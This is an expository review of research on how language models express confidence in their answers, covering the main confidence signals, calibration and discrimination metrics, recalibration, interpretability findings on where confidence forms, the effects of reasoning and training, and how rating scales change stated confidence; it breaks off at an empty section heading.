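# How interaction format affects the confidence language models express in their own answers

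## What is a model's confidence, and how is it measured?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. People use these models to answer questions, hold long conversations and carry out whole jobs with software tools, and the models make mistakes in all of these settings. A model's confidence in an answer is an estimate, expressed as a number or a phrase, of how likely the answer is to be right. It matters because a person or another program has to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

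Researchers measure a model's confidence in four main ways, which can give different values for the same answer. Each value may also change when researchers ask the question in a different setting.

### One question, four signals

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The correct answer is Thomas Jefferson. The first three figures below are invented for illustration, and the fourth comes from a real example prompt.

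Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it as a product, in which $q_t$ stands for the probability of the $t$-th token once the question and the earlier tokens are given:

$$\text{token confidence} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

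If the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.80 and then gives "Jefferson" 0.95, the token confidence is their product, 0.76. Longer answers multiply more probabilities and so score lower, which is why researchers often take the $T$-th root, here 0.87. Either way, the number measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in the claim it expresses. "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are the same answer, yet they split the probability between them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the many ways of answering "Paris". A false sentence can also have high token probabilities if each word fits the words around it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

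Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase in which the model says how likely its answer is to be right. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)", to which a model might reply with Thomas Jefferson and 0.95. Anyone can collect stated confidence from any model, whereas many companies do not release token probabilities. But the model generates both the name and the 0.95 as text, and the 0.95 need not match the probability the model assigned to the name's tokens.

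To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model the original question with a proposed answer, asks whether that answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true", say 0.88. The proposed answer can come from the model or from another source.

Sampled confidence, which papers call self-consistency, is the share of repeated, independent samples that give the same answer. With $M$ samples $\hat{y}_i$ and an answer $\tilde{y}$ it is

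$$C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}\}$$

The example prompt from Kadavath and colleagues lists five sampled answers: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington. Jefferson appears twice, a frequency of 40%. Five samples take about five times as much compute as one, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same. For trivia questions, Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to decide this.

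### Four formats

Format here means the setting in which a researcher obtains the model's answer and confidence. A single question is one plain exchange, such as "Who was the third president, and how sure are you?" With a form-like prompt, the model gives the same information in fixed fields, scales or categories. For example, it might fill in one line for its guess and another for the probability, or choose from a list of phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

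In a multi-turn conversation, the question might come up after ten messages about American history. The user might then object that the answer is surely Madison, and the researcher can record the model's confidence before and after the objection. In an agentic task, the model uses tools over many steps. For example, a model asked to correct the list of presidents on a school's website might search the web, edit the page, run the site's tests and then state the probability that the correction works. The answer is then a whole piece of work that no short string of words can represent, so token confidence hardly applies.

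The formats overlap. Tian and colleagues' prompt is a form with two fields, but they also tried a version that asks for the answer in one turn and the probability in the next, which is a very short conversation.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can sit at the wrong level, and it can fail to tell right answers from wrong ones. These are separate faults.

Calibration concerns the level. It is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p$ for every $p$: of 100 answers at 80%, 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages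 the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

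Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and attaches 90% to every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If the model attaches 60% to every answer instead, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The confidences still can't help anyone find the 40 errors, because every answer has the same one, and the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The last row of the table adds a model whose confidence does help separate right answers from wrong ones.

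| Confidence on 100 answers, 60 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its stated confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

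Whether AUROC is enough depends on how the confidence is used, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in deployment than calibration because it ignores whether confidence matches accuracy. An overseer with time to check ten answers out of a hundred needs to know which ones are most likely to be wrong, and a ranking is enough for that. Someone weighing the harm of a wrong action against the harm of a delay also needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong.

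Comparing ECE values across papers also requires care, because papers group predictions into bins differently. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts confidence scores afterwards, using data on how often past answers were right. The two common methods rescale the log-odds of the confidence, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the result back into a probability with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Platt scaling fits a stretch $a$ and a shift $b$, and outputs $\sigma(az+b)$. Temperature scaling fits only a temperature $T$, and outputs $\sigma(z/T)$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this is Platt scaling without the shift. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and a temperature of about 5.4 turns 90% into 60%. This moves a model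 from the first row of the table to the second. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a rescaling that preserves the order cannot change it, and reaching the third row takes new information about the individual answers.

The shift in Platt scaling lets it correct some errors that temperature scaling cannot. Temperature scaling can lower a stated confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it, so it cannot correct the confidence of a model that is right only a third of the time when it states 90%. This probably explains why, on one text-rating task in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT-5-nano's stated confidence from 0.446 to 0.007, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.327.

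Either correction assumes that new answers resemble the ones used to fit it, and may be unreliable when they don't. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia and 0.606 on Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word. Adding Lambada and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on Lambada to 0.853. A correction fitted on single questions may perform just as poorly when applied to an agent's work.

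### What the first studies found, and what has changed

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's token confidence was well calibrated, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. The researchers then had the models judge whether their own sampled answers were true. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, though the examples improved the overall level of confidence more than they improved how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

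Before selling such models, companies train them further to behave as chat assistants, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The models then concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching it to how often each answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues found that token calibration was worse in a chat-trained model and that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored it. OpenAI reported a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4, and Tian and colleagues reproduced it with Llama 2 70B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) attributes most of the loss to the training itself and a little to the chat layout.

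Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on up to 1,000 questions from each of three factual datasets and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities. They estimated those probabilities from ten samples per question, so the comparison is between stated and sampled confidence. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled confidence. Much of the gain came from asking for several guesses at once. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 for sampled confidence, 0.201 for stated confidence with one guess, and 0.056 for stated confidence with four. With one guess, Claude 1 and Claude 2 had worse calibration on SciQ for stated confidence than for sampled confidence.

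Xiong and colleagues found less encouraging results. Across five models and eight datasets, stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as it does when people talk. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sampling several answers improved AUROC. On GSM8K, five samples from GPT-3.5 gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for a single stated number. On professional law questions the gain was much smaller, from 0.52 to 0.66.

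Newer large models state confidence that is closer to their actual accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and a Brier score of 0.103, with 76% of its answers right, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.169 and a Brier score of 0.251, with 58% right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that is also recent, had a worse ECE than both, at 0.344. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion parameters still state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

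Since 2023, it has become less clear which signal to prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations and found that sampled confidence was well calibrated in models without chat training when they answered directly, but often too high in models with chat training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found P(True) better calibrated than stated percentages in all six open models they tested. For Llama 3.1 70B in the chat layout, the ECE was 0.11 for P(True) and 0.41 for stated percentages. In the earlier result, GPT-3.5's stated numbers beat its P(True), but the newer test asked for a confidence in every answer option, including the three wrong ones, which penalizes a model that states 90% for any option it is shown. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard, graduate-level science questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were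 0.31 for sampled confidence, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), which are too close to separate with so few questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Telling a format effect from a hard task

To show that format changes confidence, an experiment must change only the format and keep the model, questions and answers the same. In the cleanest design, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same question and answer twice, with the answer once in the model's message and once in the user's. Any difference in confidence must then come from the answer's placement.

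Most comparisons don't meet this standard. When Tian and colleagues moved the request for a probability into a second turn, GPT-3.5's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131. The model also generated new answers under each prompt, so part of the increase may come from changes in the answers rather than from the extra turn. Xiong and colleagues found the same problem in their own data, where step-by-step prompts lowered the ECE largely because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which had stayed between 80% and 100%.

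A difference in task difficulty alone can look like an effect of format. Suppose a model always states 85% confidence. If it gets 80% of trivia questions right but succeeds at 40% of software repair tasks as an agent, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 5 points on trivia and 45 points on repair. A reader comparing these results would conclude that agentic work makes the model more overconfident, even though it stated the same confidence on both tasks.

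People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that overconfidence must grow when confidence falls less than accuracy. Models seem especially prone to this effect. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had twelve models rate the effort a task would take, then compared the success rate those ratings implied with actual accuracy. For all twelve, the gap shifted towards overconfidence on the harder tasks, from 0.015 to 0.257 for the GPT model. Shifts this large complicate comparisons between formats. With the same prompt and the same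 model, GPT-4, Xiong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.085 on business ethics and 0.31 on arithmetic.

Agentic tasks rarely have an equivalent single question, which makes it hard to compare a model's confidence on the same task across formats. Researchers can instead keep a finished piece of work unchanged and ask the model about it in several ways. They can also vary difficulty within each format and compare confidence at equal accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* introduces a task, LifeEval, that varies difficulty while holding its other features constant.

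Switching from ECE to AUROC does not remove the problem, because AUROC depends on the mix of questions. A set that combines trivial and impossible questions inflates the AUROC of any confidence score that separates the two, whereas a set of uniformly hard questions does not. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) criticises AUROC for its behaviour when task performance varies and recommends meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory that lets researchers judge discrimination relative to performance on the task. The paper acknowledges that even this relative measure may not be wholly independent of performance.

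## How does a model arrive at the number it states, and does reasoning first help?

When a model answers a question and then states 90% confidence, it could compute that number when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it could assess the answer while producing it, store the result and retrieve it when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these the just-in-time hypothesis and the cached retrieval hypothesis. The difference matters for format because, if the assessment already exists when the request arrives, the wording of the request can change how the model reports it but not the assessment itself.

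### Where the assessment forms

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied, has 62. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed at that token so far. Attention moves information between these activations, but only from earlier tokens to later ones.

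The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier. A line break followed the answer, then instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model then stated its class. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

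The key token is the line break, which comes after the whole answer but before any mention of confidence. Its activation can therefore draw on the full answer. If that activation already holds a confidence assessment, the model made the assessment unprompted. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the assessment should first appear at the final colon.

The researchers began with steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to an activation and watching the output. They averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference between the averages reflected confidence rather than correctness. On new questions they changed a token's activation $r$ to

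$$\tilde{r} = r + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{high}}$ and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ are the two averages, with their difference scaled to a small fraction of the activation's size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the pattern at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same change worked at the final colon, but later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break it did nothing.

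The researchers next used patching, which tests whether a token's activation is enough to restore a behaviour. They replaced every token of the answer with an uninformative average, and Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. They also ran the reverse test, called noising, in which they left the answer intact and overwrote only the line break's activation with an average. This partly disrupted the stated confidence, so the model does use the line break's activation.

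These results leave open whether the activation at the line break represents confidence or just the content of the answer, so the researchers swapped this activation between questions. When a confidently answered question received the activation from a doubtfully answered one, the model gave a lower confidence rating, even though the text of the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions answered with similar confidence did not consistently raise or lower it.

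The researchers traced how confidence information reaches the rating by blocking attention between tokens in a very short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. Confidence information therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

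With the long ten-class prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the 100 or so tokens of instructions between them relay the information. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from accessing the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break access it, 40% changed, so a large part of the information reaches the rating through other tokens. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

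Strictly, these experiments show that Gemma assesses an answer when reading it, before anyone asks how confident it is, not that it does so while producing the answer. Gemma read its answer in a new prompt. The researchers reason that this makes no difference because an activation depends only on the tokens before it, but those tokens were not the same. In the run that produced the answers, the confidence instructions came first.

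### More than token confidence, and how far the result extends

The stored assessment seems to be more than a copy of token confidence. Kumaran and colleagues predicted Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum. These explained 10% of the variation, and the activation at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and noising the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence.

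The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from generating it. However, this richer assessment is not more accurate. The 38% is variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and token confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

The main pattern held for Gemma with a 0–100 scale, on mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions. It also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, though steering had weaker effects. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping worked at its line break too, but adding noise there had no effect. Information about confidence built up during the reasoning and was strongest at its last token, so it could probably reach the final colon from there instead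 of from the line break.

Except with Magistral, these tests cover short answers, typically a few tokens long, with reasoning switched off. All three models are also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

### Does confidence change what the model does?

A stored assessment matters more if the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests this by looking at whether a model answers or abstains. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and again allowed no written reasoning.

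In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling, and separately asked the models to state their confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In the second phase, the researchers added a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time. A rise of 0.1 in its first-phase option probability predicted a drop of about 12 percentage points in its chance of abstaining, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence affected abstaining roughly ten times as much as question difficulty, how easily Wikipedia searches turned up relevant text, or the question's topic and phrasing.

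The third phase tested causation by steering Gemma's confidence. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

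This phase is weaker evidence than the size of the swing suggests. The researchers built the steering pattern by contrasting cases where the best answer had a much higher probability than abstaining with cases where it had little advantage. Such a pattern should change how often the model abstains whether or not it represents the chance of being right. The 67% share has a similar weakness. The model abstains when abstaining is the most probable option, so shifting probability away from that option is nearly the same as making the model abstain less.

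In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence still predicted which questions it skipped. But it did not follow the rule exactly, since at 80% confidence it abstained half the time when the threshold was 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

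In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for option probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with newer models. Each model answered, stated its confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. In four models without reasoning, confidence on the ten-class scale predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For option probabilities, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

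A model that withheld every answer below some stated confidence would show the same gap. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Gemma's activation after the answer also reflected the later decision to give or withhold it more than whether it was right. The stored assessment may therefore be closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of whether it is true.

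### What this predicts for format

What follows is inference, because Kumaran and colleagues compared a few confidence scales but did not test paraphrases or instructions to respond confidently or doubtfully. They also did not compare a single question with a conversation or an agentic task.

Because attention only reaches backwards, the assessment stored at the line break after the answer can be altered by earlier messages, the phrasing of the question, any reasoning, the wording of the answer and any label showing whose answer it is. Later text, such as a rating scale or the request for a number, can only affect how the model retrieves that assessment and translates it into a number.

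If a form-like prompt lists its fields and scale before the answer, they could therefore influence both the assessment and its translation into a number. If the scale follows the answer, it could influence only the translation. One result from the Gemma experiments is consistent with this. For the same questions and answers, ratings given when the confidence instructions came first correlated at only 0.63 with ratings given when they came last. The two prompts also differed in other details, so placement may not explain all of the disagreement.

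Translating an internal assessment into a stated number can by itself introduce a lot of error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that push the number up whether the answer is right or wrong. Adjusting just ten of them improved calibration considerably. If a format affects only the translation, it should mostly raise or lower stated confidence and leave the ranking of answers largely intact, so recalibration could correct it. If it changes the assessment itself, AUROC may change too, and recalibration will not restore it. A coarse scale can also lower AUROC without changing the assessment, because it gives different answers the same rating.

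In a conversation, a user's objection to an answer doesn't change the assessment the model has already made, but the model can form a new one from everything said since. In an agentic task, there may be no single token that sums up the work, and Magistral's results suggest that the assessment would then be spread across the record of what the model did. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that stated confidence in the same unfinished reasoning was higher, on average, when additional context accompanied the problem than in the baseline setting, which is a direct sign that context matters.

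### Reasoning before stating the number

Reasoning comes before the answer, so by the same logic it could improve the assessment itself. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same underlying models. Across six datasets, the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the other three, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. All three used multiple-choice questions, where a model can tell that something has gone wrong if its answer isn't among the options.

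Reasoning models usually get more answers right, which by itself reduces overconfidence. Trivia questions help separate this effect from reasoning's effect on stated confidence, because reasoning does little to improve recall. Podolak and Verma (*Read Your Own Mind*, 2025) controlled the amount of reasoning in one of the same models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They cut its reasoning off at a set number of tokens, and if it finished early they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The table gives results from both papers, with less reasoning on the left of each arrow.

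| Comparison | Answers right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, NonambigQA (factual questions) | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| Podolak and Verma: no reasoning → 200 tokens, factual questions | 51% → 53% | not reported | 0.66 → 0.84 |
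| No reasoning → 200 tokens, mathematics | 27% → 56% | not reported | 0.59 → 0.73 |

The third row is the most informative because GLM-Z1 got fewer answers right but still gave better confidence estimates. In the first row, reasoning brought the level of confidence much closer to accuracy but barely improved discrimination.

The evidence suggests that reasoning about an answer improves calibration more than reasoning about one's confidence in it. Yoon and colleagues asked every model to do both, one after the other, before choosing a confidence class. They stopped the reasoning models at successive points and found that calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. In one example, the model's answer was Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Removing such detours from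 the reasoning made calibration worse. Asking the model to reason explicitly about its confidence brought only limited gains.

Podolak and Verma's experiment cannot separate the two because they told the model to "reason not only about the final answer, but also about your confidence."

They draw the stronger conclusion that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to write out alternatives first. To support this, they had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, predict the final answer from the finished reasoning. Its uncertainty identified wrong answers about as well (AUROC 0.841) as the first model's stated confidence did (0.851).

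This rests on thin evidence and conflicts with the stored assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found. The test covered 270 questions and one reasoning model, which may do badly when forced to answer without reasoning. The two sets of scores were equally accurate but correlated at 0.57, so they were not the same signal. Gemma's stated confidence on trivia had an AUROC of 0.71 without any reasoning. More likely, models store an assessment with or without reasoning, and reasoning gives them more to base it on.

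Reasoning does not improve every measure of confidence. In models that handle both images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that written reasoning raised token confidence whether or not the answer was right. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the words of the final answer become easy to predict, so their probability mostly measures agreement with the reasoning. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. For stated confidence, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets led to overconfidence. It set those budgets through instructions, such as asking for two or three sentences of reasoning, whereas Yoon and colleagues studied long, self-correcting chains.

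### Why reasoning models are still overconfident

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. Stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and wrong answers also received high values. Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.344 with 59% of answers right across eight mathematics benchmarks, and an ECE of 0.469 with 45% right across eight other benchmarks, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension.

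These figures are compatible with the earlier ones. Yoon and colleagues showed only that reasoning models do better than comparable non-reasoning models, whose stated confidence is badly inflated. They too noted that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely went below 55%, and their models were about four times the size of Qwen3-8B. Reasoning reduces the inflation, but stated confidence often remains too high.

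The obvious remedy is to reward the model for accurate confidence during reinforcement learning. One such method, RLCR, gives a response the reward $z - (c - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. Wang and colleagues show why this works slowly. The model learns only from values it actually states. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for it and $J$ the average reward, then the push on that value's score $\eta_i$ is

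$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training gives almost no push to a confidence value the model almost never states, no matter how good that value would be. If the model states 95% in 98 of 100 attempts, the pushes on all values total at most 0.04, even when 95% is far too high. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

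Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. For each question they sample 50 responses, calculate the share $q$ that are right, and set each response's confidence target halfway between $q$ and its own outcome:

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then pick equal numbers of responses for every target value, so the model trains on low and medium confidence as often as high. It learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

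Training with CalibSFT before RLCR reduced average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the other benchmarks, without lowering accuracy. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 in mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the other benchmarks. Using CalibSFT before each of the four other reinforcement learning methods tested also improved average ECE and AUROC. CalibSFT alone cut ECE but lowered AUROC outside mathematics from 0.657 to 0.612.

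The target in CalibSFT combines two quantities that *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) treats separately. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, which corresponds to $q$. After reasoning, it can estimate whether the particular answer it reached is right, which corresponds to $z$. A format that puts confidence first therefore elicits a different estimate from one that puts it last, and the two numbers can differ without either being wrong.

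## Do the wording and layout of a single question or form change the confidence?

A rating scale that comes after the answer can change how a model reports its confidence, but not the assessment it has already made. Several experiments measure the size of these reporting effects by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. They also show a larger effect on token confidence, which can change substantially with the wording of the instruction even when the answer stays the same.

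### The numerical scale

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,136 questions about general knowledge, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model answered and then stated its confidence as a whole number within a given range.

On the usual 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right on 85% of those questions.

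The researchers then changed the scale and measured discrimination with meta-d′. They chose a cutoff and compared $H$, the share of right answers with confidence above it, with $F$, the share of wrong answers above it:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones have confidence above the cutoff, meta-d′ is about 1.37. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, the corresponding measure for the task itself, gives an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 means the stated confidence loses none of the information the model had. The table shows this ratio for four of the models.

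| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, including a seventh that the researchers added as a check. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale was between 0.03 and 0.08, and it stayed the same size when they retested two of the models with more random sampling.

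This advantage likely arises because models use 90, 95 and 100 out of habit in a way they don't use 18, 19 and 20, which would mean the loss occurs when the model turns its assessment into a number. Resolution can't explain the advantage, because the models chose multiples of five about 90% of the time or more on the 0–100 scale. Those multiples match the values on the 0–20 scale, so in practice both scales offered the same 21 choices.

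Models handled unusual ranges worse. On a 3–38 scale, between 8.6% and 21.2% of responses fell well outside the permitted range. On a 60–100 scale, the models bunched even more tightly near the top. However, part of the drop in the last column may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang rescaled all confidences to 0–1 and used cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95. A stated 95 becomes 0.95 on the usual scale but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so it falls below the lower cutoff even if the model answers the same way.

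### Key words and verbal categories

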